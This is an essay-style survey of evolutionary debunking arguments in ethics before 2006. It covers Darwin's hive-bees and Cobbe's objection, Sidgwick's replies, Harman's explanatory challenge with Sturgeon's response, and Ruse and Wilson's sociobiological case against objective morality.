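# Evolutionary debunking in ethics before 2006: Darwin, Harman, Ruse and Wilson, and Gibbard

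## Darwin's hive-bees and the Victorian dispute, 1871 to 1876

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs removes our reason to think they match independent moral facts. Its biological premise is that natural selection favoured ancestors who looked after their children and were loyal to their neighbours, and that we approve of such conduct because we descend from them. Its philosophical premise is that this explanation holds whether or not the conduct is right, so the strength of our conviction is no evidence that it is right. The best-known versions, by the philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, date from 2006.

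Explaining a belief does not show that it is false. Suppose a man discovers that he believes his brother is in Lisbon only because a hypnotist put the idea in his head. His brother may still be in Lisbon, but the man has lost his reason for thinking so, because a hypnotist's suggestion has no connection with where his brother is. A teacher's testimony also explains beliefs, but it usually doesn't undermine them. So a debunker has to show that a belief has the kind of cause that undermines it. The word "morality" can obscure this step. *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that scientists use the word for a set of observed capacities and feelings, whereas a philosopher who asks what morality requires means the norms we ought to follow.

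Three views of moral judgment recur in the dispute. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. According to error theory, moral judgments are untrue because they purport to state facts that don't exist. According to expressivism, a moral judgment expresses a state of mind, such as accepting a norm, rather than describing a fact. Debunking arguments challenge realism most, because realists have to explain how our evolved moral beliefs came to agree with facts that don't depend on us.

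### A conscience for any social animal

Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871) provided material for later debunking arguments, although Darwin's purpose was the opposite of debunking. In 1869 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, had denied that it could account for the noblest parts of human morality. According to the historian Piers Hale, Darwin meant to show that it could. He therefore approached conscience "exclusively from the side of natural history".

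Darwin starts with an animal that lives in a group and has social instincts. It enjoys the company of its fellows, feels some sympathy with them and does them services, though only for members of its own band. He then supposes that it has an intellect like ours, so that past actions keep passing through its mind. Hunger and the wish for revenge are strong while they last, but they fade once satisfied and are hard to recall vividly. The social instincts are always present. An animal that took food at a companion's expense will later compare a faint memory of hunger with a sympathy it still feels, and the comparison will be painful. Darwin's illustration is the swallow, which deserts a late brood when the urge to migrate overtakes her. If she could picture the nestlings dying behind her, she would feel an agony of remorse. Darwin's explanation depends on the persistence of the social instincts.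 He thought it "untenable" that they are stronger in us than hunger or lust.

Next, once the members of a group have language and can voice their wishes, common opinion about how each should act for the public good becomes the main guide to conduct. It influences them because sympathy makes them care what others think. Habit then strengthens all of this until a person obeys the more lasting impulses without a struggle. Darwin took the word "ought" to imply only an awareness of "the existence of a rule of conduct, however it may have originated", and he thought we use it in the same sense when we say that a pointer ought to point.

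Darwin had already made the general claim in the first edition of *The Descent of Man* that any animal with well-marked social instincts would acquire a moral sense as soon as its intellect came near to ours. He made a separate claim about the content of that moral sense. Just as various animals have some sense of beauty but admire quite different things, he thought, intelligent social animals might all have a sense of right and wrong but follow very different lines of conduct. A reader could accept that conscience would arise in any such species and still doubt that it would vary so widely.

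The hive-bees are Darwin's extreme case of variation. If human beings were "reared under precisely the same conditions as hive-bees", he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers "would strive to kill their fertile daughters", and nobody would interfere. In a hive, the workers are females that ordinarily do not breed, and they kill the drones, which are their brothers. A queen kills young queens, which are her daughters and possible rivals. Darwin believed that selection had favoured both instincts because the killing served the community. A bee with a human intellect would then feel the lasting instinct, suffer when she had gone against it, and conclude that she ought to have done the killing. The passage was in the first edition of 1871, but Darwin added the paragraph answering his critics only in the second edition, in 1874.

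### "Provincial prejudice"

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer and campaigner, saw at once what the bees might imply. She held that we know the moral law by intuition and that God is its author. Her essay "Darwinism in Morals" appeared in the *Theological Review* in April 1871 and again in a book of 1872; Stone reprints it with notes in *Frances Power Cobbe*. Darwin dated the article April 1872 when he cited it, but a notice of it had appeared in The Spectator on 15 April 1871. She did not object to evolution itself. Stone writes in *Darwinism and Morality in Frances Power Cobbe (1822–1904)* that in the 1860s Cobbe took natural selection to be the way God's plan worked itself out.

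In part of the essay, Cobbe attacked Darwin's psychology. She denied that kindly feeling returns by itself after we have hurt someone. She observed that we usually dislike the victim more, and that goodwill comes back last, after the apology. She also distinguished regret from remorse with two cases. In one, a man accidentally causes a friend's death at sea while trying to help him. In the other, he withholds the means of safety out of jealousy or anger. He feels remorse only in the second case, and Cobbe could not see how inherited experience of what is useful would produce that feeling. Darwin can answer that the man gave way to a passing impulse only in the second case, but it is less clear whether this explains the peculiar horror of remorse. In the 1874 text, he replied only that remorse stands to repentance as rage does to anger.

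The bees troubled Cobbe far more. She argued that if Darwin was right, the moral sense corresponds to no lasting reality outside us. It is only "the provincial prejudice, as we may describe it, of this little world", and better-informed people on Mars might smile at it. She warned that general acceptance of the theory would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". In 1883 Cobbe recalled that Darwin had smiled at this warning, and she declined to retract it.

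She accepted that duties vary with circumstances. She compared ethics to geometry, where we know by reasoning how the area of a triangle relates to that of a rectangle but have to measure a particular field to find out whether the rule applies to it. In a world where nobody needed food there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no crime of murder, yet the principle of benevolence would be the same as it is here. But in the hive, she argued, the principles themselves would be "transformed or reversed". She thought benevolence could not be stretched to cover the workers' killing of the drones.

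Cobbe argued that if Darwin's theory holds, right and wrong do not exist outside our minds. But she thought the theory does not fit the moral history of mankind, so we may go on trusting conscience as the transcript of a divine law. Lillehammer observes in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that many later writers accept both the Darwinian account of the moral faculty and the sceptical consequences that Cobbe gave as a reason to reject it.

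### Darwin's answers

Darwin's first answer came within days, in a letter Emma Darwin wrote to Cobbe on 14 April 1871. She passed on his view that in the imagined hive the principle of acting for the good of the community and the species "wd still hold sovereign sway". Darwin wrote the same day to John Morley, who had reviewed the book for the *Pall Mall Gazette*, and was amused at how differently Morley had taken the example from Cobbe. Morley thought the bees clearly illustrated how deeply the foundations of morality lie in the conditions of social life.

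Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge utilitarian, reviewed Cobbe's book in June 1872 and thought she had misread Darwin. He took Darwin to mean only that in other circumstances other acts would promote the general happiness. He also wrote that a "superior bee" would surely "aspire to a milder solution" of the hive's population question.

Darwin replied to Sidgwick and Cobbe in 1874. Against Sidgwick, he argued that one might doubt a superior bee would solve the population problem more mildly, since humans, or at least the peoples he called savages, had solved it by female infanticide, polyandry and promiscuity. He thought Cobbe had forgotten that the bees' instincts arose "for the good of the community". He hoped that few people held their belief in the permanence of virtue "on so weak a tenure".

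Nothing in the chapter indicates that Darwin thought morality an illusion. He called slavery "a great crime" and noted that even the most civilised nations had only recently come to regard it as one, which suggests he thought a whole society could be mistaken. He also gave reason a role in extending sympathy. As small tribes united into larger communities, he thought, each member would see by "the simplest reason" that they should extend sympathy to strangers of the same nation. After that, only an artificial barrier would keep it from reaching all nations and races. He expected the moral standard to keep rising.

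The good of the community partly answers Cobbe. If workers and human beings both act for the good of their community, then fratricide in the hive is a local application of a shared principle, which is the sort of variation Cobbe allowed. But the principle itself is a problem. In the 1871 text of *The Descent of Man*, Darwin proposed as the "test of morality" the general good, which he defined as the rearing of as many individuals as possible in full vigour and health, with all their faculties perfect. He also reported that people had thought infanticide, especially of girls, "good for the tribe, or at least not injurious". Lillehammer argues that unless Darwin can show that such practices did not arise for the good of the community, his answer commits him to approving of them, and it is not clear that he would or should. Darwin could reply that these people were mistaken, since he held that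 communities often misjudge their own welfare. Even so, the wrongness of killing infant girls would then depend on its effect on the health of the tribe, and he would have to approve of it wherever that effect was good.

Darwin took the community's good as the test of morality because the social instincts had developed for it. A creature whose instincts had developed for something else could by the same reasoning arrive at a different test, and Cobbe complained that Darwin had left no means of choosing between them. Darwin never explained when and why a change in circumstances justifies a change in moral belief.

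### Companions in guilt

Sidgwick (1876) returned to the subject in *The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice*, published in the first issue of the journal *Mind* in January 1876. He rejected Darwin's test, objecting that, taken strictly, it reduces living well to merely living, so that greater fertility would outweigh "the finest moral and intellectual endowments". But he did not think that evolution discredits conscience.

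He argued that if human beings evolved, then some ancestor had no moral consciousness, and the moral faculty developed out of simpler feelings and cognitions. This is equally so for every moral principle anyone has ever held, so we cannot use that origin alone to tell true principles from false ones. If it discredited all of them, it would also discredit every other faculty, since each is the outcome of a long development. We would then have "no faculty stable and trustworthy", including whatever faculties led us to believe in evolution. Higher mathematics developed long after the moral faculty was fully active, and it is among our most secure knowledge. Philosophers now call this a companions-in-guilt reply, which holds that an argument against moral beliefs would equally discredit beliefs we are sure of, such as those of mathematics.

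Sidgwick found it puzzling that anyone cared about the origin of conscience. He attributed this interest to Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and moralist, who had led English writers to treat conscience as an impulse whose authority rests on the original constitution of human nature. Sidgwick thought that for anyone who regards conscience as a faculty of rational insight, its history matters no more than the history of our perception of space matters to a geometer.

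Lillehammer thinks the reply powerful but "too good to be true". The bees raise what he calls the contingency challenge, which does not depend on the length of the development: we would hold different moral beliefs had we evolved differently, even if the moral facts were the same. Suppose that fratricide is wrong, and would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Had our ancestors lived as bees do, we would approve of it. The process that gave us our belief could quite easily have given us the opposite one, so if we have the right one, it looks like luck. Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson later made a similar point with an imagined alien species. Elementary arithmetic and beliefs about ordinary objects such as stones and trees seem to be in a better position. A creature needs them to find its way about, so our species would presumably have acquired them in most of its possible histories. If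 that is correct, mathematics does not face the same challenge and is not a companion in guilt.

This is a good objection to the reply as a general defence, though slightly unfair to Sidgwick. He was discussing evolution in its widest sense, the mere denial of special creation, and he said that derivation settles nothing "apart from any particular theory as to the modus derivandi" (how the derivation took place). A theory on which conscience varies with a species' way of life is such a particular theory. In a later paper, which Lillehammer quotes, he said that anyone using such a theory to discredit an apparently self-evident proposition by its origin must show from experience that its causes are "more likely to produce a false belief than a true one". He could not recall anyone attempting this systematically.

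The condition is perhaps too demanding. Someone who settles yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will be right about half the time but has no reason to trust any of the answers. We also seem unable to learn from experience how often moral beliefs are false unless we already have an independent way of telling which are true.

The contingency challenge also has a weakness, because it works only if the moral facts stay the same when the animals change. Cobbe's world without hunger shows that what is right sometimes changes with the circumstances. Perhaps fratricide is not wrong for creatures that would perish without it. The challenger has to find cases in which a different evolution would have changed the beliefs but not the facts, and identifying those cases requires some prior view of what the moral facts depend on.

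### Self-evident axioms

Sidgwick had another defence available, though he did not set it out in the 1876 paper. In *The Methods of Ethics*, published in 1874, he claimed to have found moral principles that are self-evident once clearly stated: that one ought to aim at one's own good; that the good of any one individual matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other; and that we ought to apply general rules impartially. If reason grasps these principles as it grasps the axioms of geometry, Darwin's hive-bee example gives us no reason to doubt them. Creatures reared in a hive might fail to see that each individual's good counts equally, but they would be mistaken, just as they would be if they failed to see that there is no largest prime number.

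Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, revived this defence in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), against the sociobiologists of the day. In Lillehammer's reconstruction, Singer concedes that our natural sympathies are open to debunking because they are contingent and variable. He accepts that the capacity to reason also evolved for biological reasons, but argues that a creature with this capacity can follow "objective standards of argument" whether or not it passes on more of its genes by doing so. He also holds that reason alone can reach some basic ethical principles.

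Lillehammer's first objection is that the axioms may be too indeterminate to guide anyone. We can't use the principle of benevolence to condemn the worker bees until we know what is good for a bee. Sidgwick's answer was pleasure, but that is far from self-evident, and Darwin preferred a different standard. Sidgwick himself warned against "sham axioms", which are certain only because they have almost no content.

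The axioms can also conflict. When a person must choose between their own good and the general good, and no afterlife will make up the loss, prudence requires one act and benevolence the other. Sidgwick ended his book without a way to decide between them. He conceded that non-rational impulses would then have to decide, and those impulses would include some of the sympathies whose evolutionary history had raised the doubt.

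Lillehammer's remaining objection is that the axioms may themselves be contingent. On the historian J. B. Schneewind's reading of Sidgwick, they state what reason requires of action under the basic conditions of human life. Under different conditions, what reason would require is an open question, whether for humanoid bees or for human beings who had grown more like them. This seems the most serious of the three difficulties, because the whole defence depends on an analogy with arithmetic, and the analogy fails if the axioms, unlike the fact that seven is prime, hold only for creatures who live as we do.

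Lillehammer still does not think the debunkers win. He argues that we can only begin from the moral beliefs we have, and test them against one another and against what we learn about the world, including the causes of those beliefs. Some prejudices will not survive the test, but it is hard to imagine it leading us to accept torturing our neighbours for fun. If the bees could keep the hive going without the killing, we could reasonably count the change as an improvement, much as Sidgwick supposed. If they could not, we might have to withhold judgment. A determined sceptic will answer that testing moral beliefs against one another is no check when evolution has shaped them all. Lillehammer replies that the sceptic still needs an argument that evolution has distorted all our moral beliefs, and that reflection informed by the facts of evolution could not correct the distortion.

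## Harman's question: do moral facts explain anything? 1977

Sidgwick thought that discrediting a moral belief by its origin required showing that its causes tend to produce false beliefs. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman raised a doubt that doesn't require this. In *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), he asked whether the truth of a moral belief ever helps to explain why somebody holds it. If it never does, the fact that people hold the belief seems to be no evidence that it is true, even if nothing about its causes is especially misleading. The chapter does not mention evolution.

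Harman begins with the principle that, given the choice, we should always have five people alive and one dead rather than the reverse. A doctor in an emergency room can save either one badly injured patient or five others. It seems right to save the five, which confirms the principle. Then he imagines five patients who each need a different organ, and a healthy man in Room 306, in hospital for tests, whose organs would save them all. Under the principle, the doctor should cut him up, but surely that would be wrong, so this case counts against the principle. Physicists also run thought experiments, comparing a hypothesis with their trained sense of what should happen, but they can test it "out in the world" as well. Harman asks whether anyone can do that with a moral principle.

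Harman allows that we can observe wrongness, because he thinks all observation depends on theory. Someone who turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight does not have to work out that this is wrong. Even to see children burning a cat, she has to know what children, cats, petrol and fire are, and the concept of a child belongs to a whole scheme of the stages of human life. Harman counts as an observation any opinion that results directly from perception, and such an opinion can be about right and wrong as easily as about anything else. It can also clash with a principle the observer holds, and then she has to give up one or the other, as scientists do. So Harman can't be accused of comparing value-laden moral judgments with pure scientific ones, since he thinks no observation is pure.

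### The proton and the cat

A physicist looks into a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a visible trail. She sees a trail and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." Her training is part of the explanation, since without it she would have seen only a streak. But her having the thought supports her theory only if it is reasonable to add that a proton really went through the chamber. If her training and expectations explained the thought equally well by themselves, it would be no evidence of a proton. The full explanation runs:

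*physical theory → proton in the chamber → vapour trail → light reaching her eye → her thought that a proton has passed*

To explain why the passer-by thinks that burning the cat is wrong, we would assume that children really are burning a cat, that she sees them, and that she has a moral sensibility that condemns such things. We don't seem to need the further assumption that burning the cat really is wrong. A moral principle may explain why the act is wrong, but the explanation goes no further, and her thought has a separate one:

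*principle that causing needless suffering is wrong → wrongness of burning the cat*

*children burning the cat, together with her moral sensibility → her thought that it is wrong*

The proton affects the physicist's eye through the trail and the light, but Harman sees no way for the wrongness of an act to affect the passer-by in a similar way.

Harman considers the possibility that the children are perverse and set fire to the cat "because it is wrong". The wrongness would then explain the act, which in turn explains what an observer sees. Harman thinks this is probably an illusion, because the children are moved by their belief that the act is wrong, and that belief would have moved them just as well if it had been mistaken.

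The break is easy to miss because "observation" has two senses. It can mean what the passer-by observes, that the children are doing wrong, or the event of her thinking so. The principle about suffering helps explain why the children are doing wrong, but it does not seem to help explain why she thinks so. In Harman's view, scientific principles are ultimately justified by explaining such events.

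The distinction also bears on a later objection by Elizabeth Tropman, who argued in 2013 that it makes no sense to demand that moral facts explain our moral beliefs unless we already take those beliefs to be credible, which is the point in dispute. Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, rejects this argument and stresses that the demand concerns the existence of a belief rather than its content. It is a psychological fact that a passer-by has a certain thought, and we can ask what caused it without deciding whether the thought is credible.

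Harman argues that observations give mathematics a kind of indirect support that he cannot find for ethics, even though numbers affect our senses no more than wrongness does. Physicists use mathematical principles to explain their observations, so those observations support the mathematics, but he thinks nobody ever needs a purely moral assumption to explain an observation. This defence covers only the mathematics that scientists use, which includes arithmetic but is far from all of mathematics.

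### The argument for nihilism

Harman's second chapter turns the contrast into an argument for nihilism, the doctrine that there are no moral facts, moral truths or moral knowledge:

1. Moral hypotheses play no part in explaining anything we observe.
2. There can be evidence for a given kind of hypothesis only if hypotheses of that kind sometimes help to explain our observations.
3. Therefore there is no evidence for our moral opinions.

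A nihilist must also infer from our having no evidence of moral facts that there are none. Harman doesn't go that far, because he thinks the premise about evidence is too strong. Facts about the average American citizen never explain what we observe of any particular American, but we still have evidence about the average citizen because we can define such facts in terms of facts about individual citizens, which do explain observations. Moral facts might be reducible to other facts in the same way. A good watch, for instance, is roughly one that keeps time and otherwise serves the interests people have in watches. But when Harman tries the same analysis on the man in Room 306, whose interests conflict with those of five dying patients, he can't say which interests settle what the doctor ought to do.

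Harman also considers colours. We may one day explain colour vision entirely in terms of surfaces, light and nerves. We would still believe in colours, although we could not define them exactly in those terms, and we would still use them in explanations, such as when we say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman finds that moral facts cannot be defined exactly, as the concept of the average citizen can, and lack the practical use that colours have. He concludes only that it "remains problematic" whether we have any reason to believe in them.

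Harman distinguishes extreme from moderate nihilism. The extreme nihilist holds that nothing is right or wrong, not even slavery or Hitler's extermination camps, and that we should abandon morality as an atheist abandons religion. This is an error theory plus a recommendation that not every error theorist makes. The moderate nihilist is an expressivist or something close to it, who thinks that moral judgments express feelings or function as commands. On that view, a moral judgment is no more defective for explaining nothing than "Alas!" or "Close the door!" is. Harman thinks even moderate nihilism conflicts with common sense, because we call moral judgments true and claim to know some of them.

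Harman did not end up a nihilist of either kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Does either moral realism or moral anti-realism explain the phenomena better* points out that he says later in the same book that there is empirical evidence for relative moral facts, which depend on people's own aims. On this reading, he is asking those who believe in moral facts to explain how these facts relate to the ordinary facts that seem to explain everything without them.

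We can know something even if its truth does not help to explain why we believe it. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, gives the example of a pot of water on a stove. A person who sees it can know that the water will boil, although the future boiling did nothing to cause the belief. Schechter's more careful version of the demand is that we lose our justification for believing in a kind of fact once we have good reason to think that such facts are no part of the best explanation of our evidence, unless the evidence already includes some of them.

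This exception lets realists say that some simple moral truths are part of our evidence from the start, so we can accept them even if they explain nothing. Schechter finds this reply promising. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, rejects the link between confirmation and explanation altogether and holds that moral claims can have empirical support even if moral facts cause nothing.

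### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that moral facts explain a good deal. In his view, Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) relates another example, that of Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Sturgeon explained Woodworth's conduct by saying that he was "no damned good". Sturgeon also thought that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America, and that this helps to explain where and when a large movement against it arose.

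He proposed a counterfactual test to check such explanations. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, then even if the assumption had been false, the fact would still have held and we could have explained it just as well. The notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* work through the cases. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that led to his orders. He would not have given them, so his depravity passes the test.

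The cat example passes the test too. Sturgeon relies on the widely held view that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If the children had not been doing wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and the passer-by would not have condemned them. But this depends on the observer. If she hated children and assumed that any child having fun was misbehaving, she would have condemned them whatever they did, and the wrongness would not explain her judgment.

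Harman might object that this changes too much. If only the wrongness were removed, and the fire and the animal's pain remained, she would surely still think the act wrong. Sturgeon agrees, but points out that this supposes that her moral outlook is wildly mistaken. If the physicist's theory were as badly mistaken, and trails like this one had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would also still have thought that a proton had passed. He concludes that the test vindicates either both observers or neither.

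The parallel is not exact. If there was no proton, something else made the trail, and the explanation of the physicist's thought needs another physical cause. But the explanation of the passer-by's thought seems just as complete if burning the cat was not wrong. Sturgeon would say that this assumes what Harman has to prove, since Sturgeon thinks the wrongness consists in the cruelty and cannot be separated from it.

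Harman answered in 1986 that passing the counterfactual test is not enough. Even if wrongness depended on natural features such as cruelty and had no effects of its own, it would still be true that if the act had not been wrong, it would not have been cruel and nobody would have condemned it. Similarly, if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, yet the barometer does not explain the storm. Harman wanted a believable account of how the wrongness contributes to the condemnation. Sturgeon replied that by this reasoning pain would explain nothing either, since it depends on physical states of the body, and that Harman needed a special reason to single out morality.

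They still disagree about when a fact explains something that a more basic fact also explains. Schechter thinks the moral fact has to be indispensable to the explanation, and that Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania make his depravity superfluous. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's account is more permissive. In their example, a sealed glass vessel cracks when the water in it boils. One group of molecules broke the glass, but the boiling ensured that some group would, so it is informative to say that the glass cracked because the water was boiling. Perhaps the wrongness of an act similarly ensures that it has some feature that people condemn, but it ensures a given observer's disapproval only if her moral sensibility is already sound, since otherwise she may not mind the ways in which the act is wrong.

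Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, observes that the most convincing moral explanations use words such as "oppressive" and "kind", which seem to both describe and evaluate. For example, oppression causes protest. But Pekka Väyrynen argues, and Cline assumes, that the evaluation is not part of the word's meaning. If so, the explanation cites an ordinary social fact, and Sturgeon has to rely on explanations that use plain goodness and wrongness, which are the least convincing. Even a good moral explanation might not favour realism. Neil Sinclair argues that expressivists can accept moral explanations too, so these cannot decide between expressivism and its rivals.

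### Upbringing and natural selection

Harman says very little about where the passer-by's moral sensibility comes from, suggesting only that she acquired it "perhaps as a result of" her moral upbringing. But her parents taught her that cruelty is wrong, and somebody taught them. A realist can suppose that at some point people came to condemn cruelty because they saw that it was wrong, and passed the belief on. The wrongness of cruelty would then indirectly help to explain her thought, much as protons help to explain the beliefs of a student who has only read about them.

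An evolutionary account could close that gap. Suppose our ancestors came to disapprove of cruelty to their companions because those who felt this way left more descendants. This explanation begins before anyone had moral beliefs and includes no claims about what is right or wrong. It might also explain why people with very different upbringings share some moral attitudes. Ruse and Wilson made an argument of this kind in 1986. The argument does not depend on Darwin's hive-bee example, because even if every intelligent social animal were bound to condemn cruelty, we could still ask whether the wrongness of cruelty helped explain why they condemned it.

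No biological finding, however, could establish Harman's premise about evidence or rule out a reduction of moral facts to natural ones. Sturgeon could accept the whole evolutionary history and say that selection made our ancestors sensitive to cruelty, and that the wrongness of cruel acts consists in their cruelty. Schechter, discussing Street's later argument, thinks evolution only draws attention to an existing problem for realists who hold that moral facts are not natural facts and cause nothing. He allows that evolution may count against realists like Sturgeon if it lowers the plausibility of particular accounts of how moral facts caused our beliefs, but one would have to examine those accounts one at a time to find out.

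## Ruse and Wilson on morality as an illusion of the genes, 1986

Darwin explained the social instincts by the good of the community. In the 1960s and early 1970s, biologists worked out how natural selection could favour helping others when helping spreads the helper's own genes. In 1986, the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse and the Harvard entomologist Edward O. Wilson used this work to argue against objective ethics. Wilson was the best-known advocate of sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour.

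### Helping relatives and returning favours

Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, names two main causes of human cooperation. One is kin selection, which W. D. Hamilton described in 1964. Relatives carry copies of many of the same genes, so a gene can spread by causing its bearer to help them. Suppose a rare gene disposes a woman to help her sister, and that she raises one fewer child as a result but her sister raises three more. Her sister has an even chance of carrying the gene too, so three extra nephews and nieces spread it as much as one and a half children of her own would, and the gene becomes more common. A first cousin has only a one in eight chance of carrying it, so three extra children of a cousin would count as three eighths of a child, and the gene would become rarer. In general, such a gene spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two, *b* is the number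 of extra children the relative raises, and *c* is the number the helper forgoes.

The other is reciprocal altruism, which Robert Trivers described in 1971 and which also works between unrelated people. Suppose a healthy man gives food to a sick neighbour, which lowers his own reproductive success by one unit and raises the neighbour's by five. If they change places a year later, each has lost one unit and gained five. A man who takes the food and never returns the favour does better still, so the practice lasts only if people can refuse to help cheats. Ruse adds that the return need not come from the person one helped. Members of a group can contribute help to a common pool and draw on it when they need it, as with an insurance policy.

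Biologists call both kinds of behaviour "altruism" even in ants, which presumably have no conscience. Ruse and Wilson also claim that humans achieve this biological altruism largely by being altruists in the ordinary sense, who help others because they think it right.

### From genes to moral codes

Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, trace morality through four stages:

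*genes → epigenetic rules → choices among the options a culture offers → moral codes*

"Epigenetic rule" is Charles Lumsden and Wilson's term for a genetically based bias in mental development that makes some choices or beliefs more likely than others. People readily acquire phobias of snakes, spiders and heights, for example, but very rarely of cars, guns or electric sockets. These rules influence people's choices without dictating them, and societies then turn those choices into codes through agreement and religious sanction. Ruse and Wilson think some epigenetic rules incline us to see certain acts as right or wrong, and that these rules work because they make morality look objective. In their view, people function better when their genes deceive them into believing in a "disinterested objective morality" that binds everyone.

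Their best-documented rule concerns colour vision rather than morality. People see a gradual change when a light slowly brightens, but when its wavelength slowly changes across the spectrum, they see four broad bands of blue, green, yellow and red, with narrow ambiguous zones between them. In one experiment, native speakers of twenty languages, including Arabic, Thai and Tzeltal, placed their colour words on a chart of the spectrum. The words fell into four clusters that matched the bands, with very few in between. Another experiment involved the Dani of New Guinea, who had very few colour words. Volunteers who were taught invented words for colours at the centre of the four bands learned about twice as quickly as those who were taught words for off-centre colours. Dani volunteers who could choose between the two vocabularies tended to prefer the central one.

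Later evidence supports the clustering better than the learning result. Paul Kay and Terry Regier reported in 2003 that colour words in 110 unwritten languages cluster far more than chance would predict. But in a 2000 study, Debi Roberson and colleagues gave a similar learning task to speakers of Berinmo in Papua New Guinea and found no advantage for the central colours.

The moral example is incest between brothers and sisters. Ruse and Wilson report that children who live closely together between birth and about the age of six are later unable to form strong sexual bonds with each other, even when they are unrelated and their elders encourage them to marry. The evidence comes from children of different families who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim, and from Chinese "minor marriages", in which a family brought up a young girl as the future wife of their son. The proposed explanation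 is that inbreeding produces more sick and dying children, so selection favoured an early sensitive period that prevents it. Taboos then reinforced the inhibition, including in societies that knew nothing of heredity.

Later researchers have disputed the kibbutz evidence. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed sixty people who had grown up in kibbutzim, and reported in 2009 that many recalled being attracted to their peers. In 2012 Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel found that the longer kibbutz members had lived with a peer, the stronger their sexual aversion to that peer and their moral disapproval of sex between peers. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect is real but weaker than Ruse and Wilson supposed.

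Even a strong effect would leave a gap in Ruse and Wilson's explanation. The elders approved of the marriages in both test cases, so the evidence is about whom people desire. It does not show how a lack of desire becomes the belief that nobody may commit incest, and it does not explain beliefs about fairness or honesty. Ruse and Wilson concede that incest "hardly" exhausts morality, and say that our concern with fairness looks like the product of reciprocal altruism.

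### Three arguments against objective ethics

Ruse and Wilson conclude from this biology that there are no moral truths outside human nature. They give three arguments, which would establish different conclusions.

Ruse and Wilson begin with an intelligent alien species whose members consider cannibalism, incest, parricide and eating one another's faeces highly moral. If we had not descended from savanna apes, they argue, we might feel just as certain that such acts are right. Darwin's hive-bees raise the same contingency challenge. But Ruse and Wilson infer that no moral principles exist outside the natures of particular species, and this does not follow. If two species disagree, one may be wrong, or they may share a principle that requires different acts of them. Ruse (1986), in *Evolutionary Ethics*, considers this second possibility in the case of termites, which must eat each other's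 faeces to recover the parasites they need for digestion. A follower of Kant could say that intelligent termites would be obeying a general duty to stay alive. Ruse and Wilson's example of incest also suits their argument badly. If the ban exists because inbreeding harms children, any intelligent species that suffers from inbreeding might well arrive at it.

Ruse and Wilson next argue that moral facts are not needed to explain moral beliefs, since the same evolution would have given us the same beliefs without them. This redundancy argument differs from the contingency challenge, in which they imagine that we evolved differently while the moral facts stayed the same. Harman had raised the same doubt about redundancy in 1977 with his example of the burning cat, but Ruse and Wilson do not cite him. They instead answer Robert Nozick by name, who had suggested in *Philosophical Explanations*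 (1981) that the thoughts our evolved dispositions produce might run parallel to moral truths.

In his own article, Ruse makes the argument by imagining two worlds that are identical except that God wants us to look after the sick in one and does not care in the other. He argues that people in both worlds would come to believe that they ought to look after the sick. To think otherwise, one would have to suppose that something beyond the reach of science had steered evolution.

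This is persuasive if moral facts depend on God's will, or if they are non-natural, as G. E. Moore believed. But Sturgeon's reply to Harman also applies here. If the wrongness of neglecting the sick consists in their suffering, a world without the wrongness would also lack the suffering, and people there might never have evolved any concern for the sick.

Ruse and Wilson also treat redundancy as proof that there is no objective morality, whereas Harman had concluded only that it remains problematic whether we have reason to believe in moral facts. Lillehammer's *Debunking morality* (2003) distinguishes three ways discoveries about morality might undermine moral judgments. One is to show that the judgments are unjustified because they rest on ignorance or false belief, but an unjustified judgment can still be true.

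Finally, Ruse and Wilson ask what reason we have to presume that evolution has brought us into line with moral truths, if there are any. For all we know, "perhaps cannibalism is obligatory". This argument claims the least and is the hardest to answer, because a realist who replies that cannibalism is obviously wrong is relying on the convictions in question. But it would show only that we are ignorant of moral truths. To argue that there are none, Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, adds the premise that an objective morality would have to reveal itself to any decent person who worked hard at finding it. Since we might be completely deceived, he concludes, there is no such morality. A realist can reject the premise, or accept it and reply that even if we could have evolved with false moral beliefs, it doesn't follow that ours are false.

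### Sounder codes

Ruse and Wilson think the epigenetic rules are much the same throughout the species, so individuals can't simply pick a morality. They also hope to improve on the moral codes we have. Selection equipped us mainly for short-term problems, such as saving a child or fighting an enemy, but a policy of felling forests may support one generation in comfort and starve the next ten. They think that the more fully we understand where moral feelings come from, "the sounder and more enduring can be the agreements".

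But if there are no moral truths, it is unclear what makes one code sounder than another. Lasting can't be enough, since a cruel code might last too. Perhaps a sound code is one that serves what people want when they are well informed. That would be consistent with denying objective ethics, and we could then use biology to help work out which rules people can live by and what effects those rules would have. We could not use it to decide how much the wants of distant generations should weigh against loyalty to one's own tribe, which Ruse and Wilson say easily overrides other bonds.

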